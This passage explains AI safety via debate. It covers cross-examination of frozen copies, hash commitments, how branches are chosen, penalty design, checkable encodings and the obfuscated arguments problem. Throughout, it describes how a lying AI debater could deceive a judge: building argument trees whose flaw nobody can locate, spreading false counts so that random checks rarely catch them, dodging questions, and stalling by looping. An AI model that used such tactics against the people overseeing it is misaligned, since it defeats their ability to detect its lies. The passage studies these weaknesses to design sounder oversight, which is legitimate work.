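*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* adds that such proofs give only lower bounds, so cross-examination with ideal debaters might reach beyond NEXP. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists cross-examination among several debate protocols that are each insufficient in some way. It asks whether researchers could add cross-examination to prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol in which one AI splits up a claim and another estimates how likely the parts are to be true. It also asks whether techniques from multi-prover proofs would help.

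### A fixed rule can replace a stored world

Barnes and colleagues describe cross-examination as forcing debaters to construct their whole argument at the start and commit to it. A debater does have to commit to its answers, but it can work out each one when asked, as long as it would have given the same answer on every other branch.

For example, the liar who always calls one composite number prime doesn't need to store the 2,097,151 claims in the tree or even think about most of them. Suppose the number is 1,000,001. When the opponent asks how many primes are in some range, the liar counts them and adds one if the range contains 1,000,001. The lie takes little work to maintain, but the opponent can still follow the false counts down to 1,000,001 and point out that it is 101 times 9,901.

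Rules like this can fix answers about objects that no computer could store. For the three-colour problem, a liar could run the name of each point through a scrambling formula and use the result to pick red, green or blue. A formula a few lines long can fix the colours of 2^100 points, but it gives the same colour to about a third of neighbouring pairs, so the judge would soon find a fault. Binding answers are therefore hard for the liar because it must find a rule whose faults are rare, or hidden well enough that the opponent cannot find them, and not because it must remember a false story.

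A frozen language model is such a rule. It consists of the model's weights, the text of the debate so far and a procedure for choosing each word, with no stored list of false facts. The model may not have computed a meaning for "between" until the opponent asked, but the probability of any given answer is the same in every fresh run of the frozen copy.

Answers that are fixed across branches can also contradict one another. A copy might always answer "yes" when asked whether 5 is between 5 and 10, but always leave out 5 when asked to write that range in symbols. Cross-examination lets the opponent quote both answers, but the opponent still has to think of the two questions.

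### Written records and cryptographic commitments

Instead of using frozen copies to stop a debater from changing its answers, people can have both debaters write out their arguments in full before anyone chooses a branch, if the arguments are small enough. Barnes and Christiano note that with enough computing power to check every step, people could skip the elaborate debate and check both written arguments using a model trained to imitate a human.

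How long a record can be depends on whether people have to read all of it. A computer can easily write out the 2,097,151 claims of the prime tree, and the judge can open just a few of them. No computer can write down the colours of 2^100 points. If people have to read the whole record, even much shorter ones are too long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a law or contract written by a language model, which they consider far too expensive for experts to read in full for every training example.

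A debater can use cryptography to commit to a long record without sending it. The debater computes a hash of each entry, a short string that changes unpredictably if the entry changes. It then hashes these strings in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string is left, which it gives to the judge. To reveal an entry later, it sends the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the judge recomputes the final string. With 1,048,576 entries and 32-byte hashes, each revealed entry needs 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes. Joe Kilian used this construction in 1992 to let a prover commit to a long proof and then reveal only the parts the checker asked to see.

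Canetti, Riva and Rothblum used hashes in refereed delegation, which closely resembles the halving debate. A client gives the same computation to several servers, at least one of which is honest. If two servers disagree about the result, the client compares short hashes of their states at different points in the computation until it finds the first step where they differ. To check that step, it needs only the few pieces of memory the step uses. Hashes also avoid the vague descriptions that troubled Barnes and colleagues. The hash of a state of about a billion bits is only 32 bytes, and revealing one bit of the state takes 30 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

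| Method | What the debater must prepare | What it fixes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | Nothing beyond the statement | The copy's answers to any question, including ones nobody foresaw | The opponent must know which questions to ask |
| Full written record | Every claim in the argument | The wording of every claim | Large arguments take too long to write |
| Hash of a full record | Every claim, and the hashes | The wording of every claim | As above, and the liar must not be able to find two records with the same hash |
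| Hash of each state when it comes up | The states that the debate reaches | Each state from the moment the debater names it | States not yet named stay open |

Both kinds of hash work only if the liar has limited computing power. With unlimited power, it could find two different records with the same hash and reveal whichever one suited the branch. The theorems about frozen copies do not need this assumption.

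Hashes and written records also fix only the words, which can still be ambiguous. Entries in mathematics and computing can be exact enough to allow only one interpretation, but those in a debate about icebergs usually can't, so someone still has to ask what the words meant.

### How a liar might get around the questions

A copy asked whether claim C is true might still evade by answering that the question is badly framed and that C is neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues reply that the liar then cannot use C to support its case, because the honest debater will quote the refusal. They suggest rephrasing the question to address the copy's complaint and, if the copy still refuses, showing the judge that it is being unhelpful. This relies on the judge recognising a bad excuse, since an honest debater should also refuse to answer a question that makes no sense. Barnes and colleagues thought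 that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

The copy can also infer from a question's wording which branch is open. In the iceberg debate, "Why would a larger displacement make the water spill?" suggests that the opponent is attacking the last step, and the copy can answer with the meaning that protects that step. A neutral question about whether the displacement includes the air reveals less. If the honest debater asks before it makes any objection, as in the prime example, there isn't yet a branch to reveal. It can also ask the question twice, hinting at a different attack each time, so that a copy that responds to the hints will contradict itself.

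Even without a hint, the copy might guess which attack is coming and prepare a matching answer. Guessing helps little if the honest debater chooses its attack after hearing the answer. Guessing could help more if someone else chooses the branch, which is a reason to ask before deciding what to object to.

Obscure questions can cause the opposite problem by making an honest debater look inconsistent. A reader of the post by Barnes and colleagues imagined elaborate versions of the question about a tree falling in the forest, on which two honest copies might well disagree. Their disagreement would show only that the question was vague. The judge can guard against this by checking whether the two answers would lead to different results on the disputed claim. Including or excluding 5 changes whether there are two primes in the range, but an opinion about the tree doesn't affect the claim being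 debated.

A copy can also settle only what its own debater meant. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers was fairly comfortable using copies to define questions that the debaters write, but less sure about using them for the original question, which a person writes. If that question is ambiguous, each debater may honestly answer a different version of it, and neither debater's frozen copy can show which version the person meant.

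### Whether the opponent can predict the answers

The honest debater has to know how the liar's copy will answer, because it can't find one error among exponentially many places by asking questions at random. Barnes and colleagues assume that two copies of the same model each know everything the other knows. A reader objected that if two identical players raced to solve separate puzzles, each would sensibly work on its own and learn nothing about the other's, even if both could see everything. Someone replied that the debaters could be two outputs of one model, sharing internal computations as well as weights, but admitted being quite uncertain about such details.

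If the opponent can predict a liar's answers, the liar has a reason to become unpredictable. But its answers also have to match those of its own frozen copies, which the opponent can question. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates must make the same move or lose, and they cannot coordinate in secret. If a team always plays rock, the other team predicts this and plays paper. If the teammates each choose at random, they match only a third of the time.

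Barnes and colleagues think that the game has no equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by switching) and that training might therefore be unstable. Gutoski's proofs help explain why an equilibrium could be missing. They use a standard theorem that guarantees one when each team can mix its joint strategies freely, for example by playing two rocks half of the time and two papers the other half. Teammates can do this only if both know which pair to play each time. Copies without a shared secret cannot know this, so the theorem does not apply to them.

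Giving each debater and its frozen copies a secret random number would let the debater mix strategies again. But it would also hide the liar's answers from the honest debater, which needs to predict them to find the error.

An honest debater doesn't face this conflict, because it can give the same true answer on every branch and is no worse off if its opponent predicts that answer. Instability seems most likely when both debaters lie, as they may early in training.

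### Substitutes for human debaters

Researchers who want to test these rules with people need something that works like a frozen copy. Barnes and colleagues propose two games.

In the first, the debaters replay part of the debate. Suppose Alice asks Bob what he meant in round two, and his answer differs from what she expected. They return to round two, Bob confirms how he will answer, and Alice may now choose different moves. If the debate ends without another surprise, each player could predict every answer that mattered, which has the same effect as if the players had committed to those answers in advance.

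Backtracking depends on good faith, because a player who is about to lose could keep claiming to be surprised, and in the worst case the game takes exponentially long. The players also need to talk openly enough to learn what the other is thinking, because they are standing in for AI debaters that are copies of each other and would supposedly know this already. Barnes and colleagues accept these conditions because they are testing a rule meant for AI systems, which would not need to backtrack.

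In the second game, each side has two players, and one from each team leaves the room. The two who remain debate, and they can write notes about what they mean, which the judge does not see. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, she can challenge him:

1. Bob's partner comes back, reads the debate and the notes only up to the statement in question, and says what it meant.
2. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and sees two explanations, one from Bob and one from his partner.
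3. Alice's partner guesses which explanation came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate.

If Bob adapted his answer to the open branch, it should look different from his partner's, and Alice's partner should guess right more than half the time. If Bob was consistent, the two explanations should be hard to tell apart.

Barnes and colleagues had not tested this game, and readers soon found a serious flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team that expects the judge to rule against it should challenge, even if its opponent is honest. One reader concluded that a challenge made without a good reason should have only a tiny chance of winning. Requiring correct guesses on five separate questions would lower a blind guesser's chance from 50% to about 3%, although Bob's team would then have to answer all five.

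Another reader suggested a simpler test, in which Bob and his partner each answer the same yes-or-no question and Alice wins if they disagree. This removes the guess, but the partners could agree beforehand always to say "yes". Randomly reversing the question for one of them, so that one hears "is 5 included?" and the other "is 5 left out?", would make that plan fail. Yes-or-no answers also leave out some differences that a person would notice between two full explanations, so the simpler test may let a liar change its meaning in ways that would be caught in the original game.

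## Choose which branches to open and which facts to check

Binding answers prevent a liar from moving the flaw in its account, but the judge still has to find it. A judge who can read only a few dozen claims out of a million depends on whoever chooses which branch to open. The judge also needs to check the last claim against something other than more claims.

### Three ways to pick a branch

If the opponent picks which branches to open, the liar can lose the debate over a single flaw. For example, if a liar overstates the number of primes up to 1,048,576 by one, an opponent who knows the true counts reaches the false leaf in 20 choices, each halving the range. The liar is safe only if the opponent can't tell where the flaw is.

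A dishonest opponent can abuse the same power. Suppose an honest debater gives the right total, but the judge would misjudge one leaf out of the million. An opponent who knows which leaf that is can dispute every count above it, lead the debate there and win. If the leaf were picked at random, the judge's mistake would decide about one debate in a million.

One of two ways to choose branches at random is to toss a coin at each split. In the prime tree, the liar puts its extra prime in one half at each split, and it escapes as soon as the coin picks the other half. It loses only if all 20 tosses pick the half with the error, which happens once in 1,048,576 debates. Barnes and colleagues state a general rule that each random choice rules out about half of the remaining errors. With 1,024 false leaves, ten random choices leave about one, and after 20 choices the chance of landing on a false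 leaf is about one in a thousand.

The other way is to let both debaters propose a branch and toss a coin to decide whose proposal counts. This is much better for an honest debater if the debate can only move to a disputed claim. The honest debater disputes only false claims and defends only true ones, so it is on the right side whichever branch the liar picks. But Barnes and Christiano found that the liar can stall by asking the same question again whenever it wins the toss. If each repeat sends the debate back to the top of a 20-level tree, the honest debater must win 20 tosses in a row, which takes about 2.1 million tosses on average.

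Their remedy is to charge for the choice. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to pick the next branch:

- If neither will pay, the debate ends.
- If one will pay, it picks.
- If both will pay, chance decides which of them picks.

Barnes and Christiano do not specify the size of the penalty, but it has to suit the depth of the tree. With scores between −0.5 and 0.5, a debater can gain at most 1 by turning a loss into a win. With a penalty of 0.01, an honest debater loses 0.2 by going down 20 levels, and a liar who loops 100 times loses as much as it could gain by winning. With a penalty of 0.06, the honest debater would lose 1.2 over the 20 levels, so if it wants a high score it would let the lie stand. The honest debater is also penalized again for every level that a loop makes it repeat. The penalty gives the liar a reason not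 to loop, but doesn't protect the honest debater from a liar who loops anyway.

| Who picks the branch | What the liar needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent | No flaw that the opponent can find | A dishonest opponent can steer to a leaf that the judge gets wrong |
| Chance, between branches | Very few flawed leaves | Rare flaws escape |
| A debater who pays | No flaw worth the price of reaching it | Small errors survive, and so do deep ones if the price is too high |

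None of these rules makes a liar keep a whole false account in order unless its answers are also binding.

### What a random check can find

Suppose a liar has written out all 1,048,576 leaves, one of them is false, and the judge opens 1,000 at random. The chance of finding the false leaf is 1,000 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.1%. To find it 95% of the time, the judge would have to open 95% of the leaves, or about 996,000.

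Common flaws are much easier to find. If a share f of the leaves is false, n random checks find at least one of them with a chance of

1 − (1 − f)^n.

For f = 1%, this reaches 95% at 299 checks. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the tree, so about 300 checks are enough for a million leaves or a trillion. As a rule of thumb, the judge needs about 3/f checks to reach 95%.

In a count, the size of the lie sets a minimum chance that a random check will expose it. A liar who adds 10,486 primes to the true total must call at least that many composite numbers prime, which is 1% of the leaves, unless it hides some of the surplus in a wrong addition. A judge who follows random paths and checks each addition along the way can catch that too. An addition can hide at most one extra prime for each leaf beneath it, and additions with more leaves beneath them lie on more paths. Each random path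 therefore has at least a k in 1,048,576 chance of exposing a surplus of k primes.

This bound holds even without commitment, when a liar makes up its counts along the way, because the liar must divide the whole surplus between two halves before the coin flip. Random checks therefore limit how far a liar can exaggerate, but they do almost nothing to catch a count that is off by one.

A single error can change the answer to many important questions. For example, one clause in a contract can let the supplier withdraw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their work on doubly-efficient debate, point to misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters cannot find the flaws themselves, people can trust a large argument only when random choices would find them. The argument has to be small enough for a search to find a single flaw,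 or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) define this condition precisely for a single AI system with no opponent. They study computations that consult an outside source, such as a person's judgement or a database, and call a computation robust if changing up to a share ε of the source's answers never changes the result. If the computation is robust and the AI system has limited computing power, the judge needs to consult the source a number of times proportional to 1/ε. But if the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check every answer.

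One proposal is to make tasks robust through repetition, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well against honest mistakes but less well against deliberate lies. If a million questions each have five versions, a liar can change the majority answer to one question by falsifying three of the five million answers. A random check is even less likely to hit one of those three than to hit a single false answer among a thousand.

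Random checks also require the AI system to commit to its answers in advance. When later questions depend on earlier answers, many slightly different records may fit what the judge has seen, and the system could otherwise choose among them after learning which entries the judge wants. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the system send checksums at the start, which are short values computed from its whole record of answers. The system must later prove that the record it used matches them.

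### When a penalty deters a lie

A low chance of detection can still deter lying if the penalty is large enough. Let p be the chance that the judge detects the lie, G the liar's gain if it escapes, and L its loss if it does not. Both G and L measure the difference from what an honest answer would have earned. On average, lying brings in

(1 − p)G − pL,

so the penalty deters when pL is greater than (1 − p)G. Put another way, L must be more than (1 − p)/p times G.

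| Chance of detection | How many times the gain the penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.095% (one flaw among 1,048,576 leaves, 1,000 checks) | 1,048 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

An ordinary debate reward cannot produce the larger ratios. If two honest debaters who give the same answer would each score 0, a successful lie gains 0.5 and a detected one loses 0.5, so lying raises a debater's expected score whenever the chance of detection is below one half. If 1% of leaves are flawed, 69 random checks raise that chance above one half, but if there is only one flaw, the judge would need to open more than half of the tree.

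Penalties deter lying less when the rules assign a debater to the false side. If honesty would certainly lose the debate, the debater scores −0.5 whether it is honest or gets caught lying, so any chance of escaping detection makes lying worthwhile. To deter lies in assigned-side debates, a designer has to penalize a caught lie more than an honest loss.

Raising the penalty also has a drawback, because judges make mistakes. Suppose the penalty is 1,048 times the gain from a win, and the judge wrongly accuses an honest debater in one debate out of 1,000. The debater then loses slightly more to false accusations, on average per debate, than it gains from a win. It might learn to avoid making claims that can be checked.

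Barnes and Christiano found the same imbalance when debaters state probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the liar wins 98% of the time. They replaced winning and losing with a scoring rule that measures how much evidence the outcome gives for one debater over the other, by comparing the logarithms of the two stated probabilities.

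Under that rule, using natural logarithms, the liar gains 0.02 when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false. With a 2% chance of being wrong, exaggerating lowers the average score if the loss is more than 49 times the gain. Here it is about 264 times the gain, so the honest 98% earns more on average. The loss grows without limit as the liar claims to be more certain. But the rule can penalize overconfidence only when the debate reaches a point where the judge learns whether the claim was true.

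### Encodings that spread a lie

A protocol could turn one flaw into many instead of making more checks or raising penalties. Error-correcting codes do something similar for messages. One such code turns a 10-bit message into 1,024 entries, one for each subset of the bits, including the empty one. Each entry records whether its subset contains an odd number of ones. Changing one bit of the message changes the entry for every subset that includes that bit, which is 512 of them. Checking one random entry therefore detects the change half the time.

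A liar could try to write entries that don't encode any message. In a valid encoding, the entries for two selections of bits determine the entry for a third, made up of the bits that appear in exactly one of the two. A judge can test this by reading three entries. This code makes long messages enormous, so practical constructions use shorter encodings in which each symbol still depends on much of the message.

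Proofs can have this property too. The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") shows how to rewrite any proof that a computer can check quickly. A checker who reads a few randomly chosen bits of the new version has a fixed chance of catching a false claim. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor extended this to debates. Every problem in PSPACE has a debate format in which the judge reads only a fixed number of bits, however long the debate is. If the first debater's claim is true, it can play so that the judge always accepts. If the claim is false, its opponent can play so that the judge rejects with at least some fixed probability. If that probability were 1%, about 300 independent rounds of reading would raise it to 95%.

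A more efficient construction, by Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, shows how the lie spreads:

1. The debaters exchange their moves in a code designed for noisy conversations, in which what each party sends depends on the exchange so far. The parties can still understand each other if someone corrupts almost an eighth of the bits.
2. If the first debater's claim is false, the opponent can now ensure that the transcript differs in a fixed share of its bits from every transcript that should convince the judge.
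3. The first debater adds a proof, in checkable form, that the transcript should convince the judge.
4. The judge reads a few random bits of the transcript and the proof. Because the transcript is so far from any acceptable one, these bits reveal a fault with a fixed probability.

A lying debater might not use the code properly, so Drucker adds a short side debate about whether it did. Condon and colleagues had already achieved a similar effect by making each debater restate all the earlier moves at every turn, which makes the debate much longer.

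This arrangement is the hardest for the liar. A false account with one hidden flaw is no longer enough, because the encoding turns that flaw into errors throughout the record.

An argument in ordinary language has no such encoding, so a false sentence in a report leaves the other sentences unchanged. Someone could encode the report letter by letter, but the judge would then learn only that the report contains the sentence, not whether the sentence is true.

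Encoded proofs can establish more than this in mathematics because every step follows a known rule, which the encoding can turn into equations. Nobody has equations for whether a clause is misleading or a study is badly designed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the PCP theorem no longer holds when a computation can consult an outside source whose inner workings are unknown. The source's answers to different questions may be unrelated. If they are, a liar can falsify one answer and encode the altered record perfectly, and a checker could detect the change only by asking the source that same question.

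Chen and colleagues describe an exception where the outside source is a low-degree polynomial. Such a polynomial cannot change at one point without changing at many others, so a single consultation is enough in their protocol. Any database can be extended into such a polynomial, but each added value generally combines entries from the whole database, and someone the judge trusts has to compute it.

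### Writing out and pointing

If the opponent knows where the flaw is, the judge doesn't need an encoding or random checks. In writing out and pointing, one debater writes down every step of a computation and the other names one wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination in *Debate is efficient with your time*, though it doesn't involve questioning a frozen copy.

The example is a logic circuit in which each gate combines two bits into one. Alice claims the circuit outputs 0, and Bob claims it outputs 1.

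1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate, or accepts.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob named. If the circuit has s gates, this takes log2(s) bits.
4. The judge reads Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which is three more bits.
5. Bob wins if the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, or if he named the output gate and Alice wrote 1 there. Otherwise, Alice wins.

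The judge reads log2(s) + 3 bits in total. For 1,048,576 gates, this is 23.

The honest side wins whether the circuit outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, Alice writes the correct values. Every gate's value then follows from its inputs and the output is 0, so Bob has no gate to name. If the circuit outputs 1 and Alice writes 1 at the output gate, Bob names that gate. If she writes 0 there instead, at least one of her values is wrong. The first wrong value, in the order the circuit computes its gates, has two correct inputs, so it cannot follow from them, and Bob names that gate.

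Following one path through the circuit, at one bit per level, takes few bits for shallow circuits but many for deep ones. A circuit with a million gates arranged 100,000 levels deep could take 100,001 bits by that method and 23 by writing out every gate's value and pointing to one gate. The second method makes the transcript much longer, because Alice has to write down a million values, most of which the judge will never see.

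The debate comes closest to the popular picture of a liar who must keep a whole false world consistent when Alice writes out every value before Bob points to a gate. Her answers are then fixed across branches. To survive, she would need them to be consistent at every gate, which is impossible if the output is false. But the lie can be small, since one wrong gate followed by correct working may be enough to produce the false output. Alice loses because Bob knows which gate is wrong.

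Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same method to prove their logarithmic limit for every problem in PSPACE. The two sides first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, how the judge would reach a verdict from the transcript, and Bob names a faulty gate. The judge checks only that gate instead of making the whole decision.

They conclude that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs only around 20 reads, however complex the problem. That figure is closer to a minimum than a general estimate. If the answer can depend on each of n input bits, the judge must be able to reach any of them. With q yes-or-no reads, where each result can determine what is read next, the judge can reach fewer than 2^q different bits. The judge therefore needs at least about log2(n) reads, which is 20 for a million bits. The number of reads also grows, very slowly, with the size of the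 computation, and a trillion gates would take 43 under the protocol.

The proofs assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. This matters little for a single circuit of manageable size, because each debater only has to compute each gate once. It matters much more for the hardest problems in PSPACE, where the debaters must first play a perfect debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debaters with limited computing power would need more of the judge's time, and what happens when the judge is a language model or a person, whose reasoning nobody can write down as a circuit.

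### Why random reading does not lower the count

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that letting the judge choose its reads at random hardly helps. If the answer can depend on each of the n input bits, such a judge still needs at least log2(n) − 3 reads in the worst case to err at most a third of the time, which is 17 reads for a million bits. This seems to contradict the theorem of Condon and colleagues, in which a fixed number of reads is enough for an input of any length.

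Condon and colleagues limit only how much of the debate the judge reads, and reading the input doesn't count toward that limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, count every bit the judge reads, including bits of the input.

The proof shows why reading the input matters. For each position in the input, it takes two inputs that differ only there and have opposite answers, and builds one transcript that fits both. In this transcript, one debater makes the moves that would be honest for the first input, and the other makes those that would be honest for the second. A judge who reads the transcript but not the disputed bit sees the same thing in both cases, so the judge must be wrong in one of them. A judge who reads too few bits misses the disputed bit at more than seven-eighths of the positions, and so errs on at least 7/16 of the cases, which is more than a third.

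For example, suppose a judge must decide whether an odd number of a million switches are on. Two debaters agree about every switch except number 412,006. The judge can't settle the dispute by reading their arguments, but can by checking that switch. Nearly all of the roughly 20 bits the judge reads serve to identify which switch to check.

### Counting human judgements

In most debates about real questions, asking a person takes more resources than any other step. Doubly-efficient debate, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, counts these human judgements separately from computing time. During training, the debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge asks them.

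When people always give the same answer to the same question, one debater again writes out the computation and the other points to a step, and checking that step takes at most one human judgement. For a computation with T steps, the honest debater's time is on the order of T log T, as in the halving debate. The judge's time falls to the order of l log T, where l is the length of one question to a person, because the judge no longer has to read whole memory states.

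People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for uncertain answers. In their example, a debater reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves one out and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the other debater does not object, the debate continues with an answer drawn at random according to that probability. If the other debater objects, the debate stops, and the judge asks many people and compares the share who see a flaw with 3/4.

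The number of people needed depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final result is to individual answers. If no answer's probability shifts by more than 0.001, the probability of the final verdict shifts by less than 0.001 × K. The judge collects

192 × d² × ln 100

answers, where d is 150K rounded up, and rejects the stated probability if it is off by at least 1/(4d). The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise this.

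The number of human answers the judge needs does not grow with the length of the computation, but it is huge. For K = 1, d is 150 and the judge needs about 20 million answers to one question to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point. Having people answer every question in the computation once would take fewer answers unless the computation had more than 20 million questions, and it would give the right verdict more than two-thirds of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the constants to make a proof work, and their computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. The theorem shows how the number of answers scales, but it does not give a number that anyone could use. A looser test would need far fewer answers, since around 400 are enough to measure a share to within five percentage points.

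Sensitivity limits this protocol much as it limits random checks. The number of answers grows with the square of K, and K can be as large as the number of steps. For a contract that one bad clause can ruin, the method may save no human effort.

### Why some checks must touch the world

All of these methods lead the judge to a claim, which the judge then needs some way to test. Suppose the refrigeration in a van carrying vaccine failed for three hours of a 12-hour journey, but a debater says the load stayed below 8°C throughout. The debater supplies 12 hourly temperatures between 3°C and 5°C, the correct average of those numbers, a delivery note and a driver's statement that matches the note. The judge can recalculate the average, compare the note with the statement and check the times against the distances, but none of these checks will reveal an inconsistency.

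More checks of this kind would not help, because the false account contains no contradictions. This is true no matter who picks the branch, whether the answers are binding, or how well an encoding would spread a contradiction. Penalties fail too, because with p = 0 the condition for deterrence becomes 0 > G, which no penalty can satisfy.

But if the crate contains a sealed sensor, the judge can compare one random hour of the debater's list with the sensor's record and have a 3 in 12 chance of finding a false entry. An opponent who knows when the refrigeration failed can tell the judge which hour to check, so one comparison settles the debate. The liar could still claim the sensor was faulty, but it would have to defend that claim, and somebody could test the sensor.

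Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for such checks by treating search results, camera images, sensor readings and the output of other software in the same way as human judgements. Their slides show how such a check can end an argument that the judge cannot follow. One debater claims it can reverse the one-way function that Bitcoin relies on, and explains its method in invented jargon. The other attaches a list of inputs and replies that the program will either take more than an hour or fail on at least one of them. The first debater hands over its code, someone runs it, and it doesn't work, so the judge doesn't need to understand the jargon.

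Human judgement is a weaker check than a sensor, because a debater who knows what people wrongly believe can make its account match their mistakes. In the caffeine review, the debater who says 3/4 wins if about three-quarters of the raters see a flaw, whether or not the study has one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when raters answer some questions wrongly.

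## Test whether anyone can find the flaw in a fixed false argument

A liar whose answers are all binding can still win if nobody can find the flaw in them. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people and reported in December 2020 that the honest debater often can't find the flaw, and that they had no fix for this.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem. The liar presents a large argument in which a few wrong steps make the conclusion false. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong, and random checks would almost never find one. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

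The judge can't just side with whoever raises that doubt, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step, and a liar can always claim it contains a mistake somewhere. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doubts. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but almost every step in the dishonest argument is right too.

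### One false leaf that nobody can point to

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a liar can build such an argument. Let F be a statement that both debaters know is false. The expression "X ⇒ Y" means "if X, then Y" and is false only when X is true and Y is false.

To argue for a false statement F, the liar picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true. It then claims that A is true and that A ⇒ F. Together these claims imply F, so the opponent can't attack the reasoning. One of the claims must be false, but neither debater can tell which, because that depends on whether A is true.

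The liar now supports each claim in the same way, using two more unsettled statements, B and C:

- Leaf 1: B ⇒ A
- Leaf 2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- Leaf 3: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- Leaf 4: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Leaves 1 and 2 together prove A, and leaves 3 and 4 together prove A ⇒ F. The truth table covers every case:

| A | B | C | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | True | True | **False** | True |
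| True | Either | False | True | True | True | **False** |
| False | True | Either | **False** | True | True | True |
| False | False | Either | True | **False** | True | True |

Exactly one leaf is false in each row. If A, B and C are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, the four rows are equally likely, so each leaf has a one-in-four chance of being the false one.

The liar can split any leaf X again with a new unsettled statement D, by claiming D ⇒ X and (D ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, both new claims are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether D is true. Each level of splitting doubles the number of leaves and halves the chance that any given leaf is false. After 20 levels there are 1,048,576 leaves, and an opponent who guesses at every split reaches the false one about once in a million debates.

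The liar could publish the whole tree before the debate. This would fix its answers across branches, so frozen copies of the liar wouldn't contradict each other. The account still wouldn't be consistent everywhere, since one leaf would fail a check, but the liar doesn't know which leaf that is, so it can't reveal it.

The logic example shows how an error can spread unnoticed, but it leaves out a requirement of real debate, where a liar arguing in ordinary language needs subclaims that a judge could check. In the example, the formulas grow longer with every split, so the final subclaims are no easier to judge than the original claim.

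Barnes and Christiano describe how a lying debater can build a false argument. The liar looks for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and, if false, be substantial enough to help prove the false answer. The liar argues for the subclaim, argues that the answer follows from it, and repeats the process for both parts. After many rounds, the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove whatever it wants.

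As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They published argument trees for an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaws without reading every node. The honest arguments they drew up for comparison were large too, and two had around 30 nodes with less than half the tree written out. The debaters' probabilities for a leaf differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

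These trees show that skilled people can write arguments whose flaws they themselves struggle to find. It is less clear whether other experts would struggle as much. When a reader asked, one of the researchers replied that they had not tested this systematically.

### A number with secret factors

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick computer test can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. The honest debater cites such a test and a proof that it works. The liar says the number is prime, picks some size X, and claims there is no prime factor below X and none above it.

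At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If it always knew, it could factor the number. The smaller factor is below the square root, about 2^1024, so choosing the correct half of the remaining range about 1,024 times would find it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring. The opponent's failure to find a mistake in that proof would then be good evidence that there isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor is very weak evidence. One reader asked why the judge couldn't just check every step of the honest proof. Barnes and Christiano worry that other obfuscated arguments won't look so different from honest ones, and point out that mathematicians have believed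 some incorrect proofs for years.

### A false count made up on demand

The prime-counting debate works differently if the honest debater no longer knows the true count for every range. Suppose both debaters know that there are 82,025 primes up to 1,048,576, but they can count exactly only in ranges of up to 1,024 numbers. For larger ranges they share a formula that gives a good estimate. (A laptop could count all these primes at once, so the example stands for a range too large for anyone to count.)

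The liar claims that there are 82,033 primes, which is eight too many, and needs a count for each half. The formula gives 43,391 for the first half and 38,634 for the second. These add up to 82,025, so the liar adds four to each:

| Range | True count | Shared estimate | Liar's claim | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 43,390 | 43,391 | 43,395 | +5 |
| Second half | 38,635 | 38,634 | 38,638 | +3 |
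| Total | 82,025 | 82,025 | 82,033 | +8 |

The liar's two claims add up to its total. Each is four above the estimate for its half, so the honest debater can't use the formula to choose between the halves and has to guess. The liar could have made fewer false claims by putting all eight extra primes in one half, but that half's count would have been noticeably above the estimate.

The liar does the same with whichever half the debate opens. On average, the excess is four primes after one split, two after the next and one after the third. After ten splits there are 1,024 small ranges with eight extra primes among them. If the formula's errors are negligible, about one debate in 128 ends on a range with an extra prime. In the other 127, the judge checks the last range and finds the liar's count correct.

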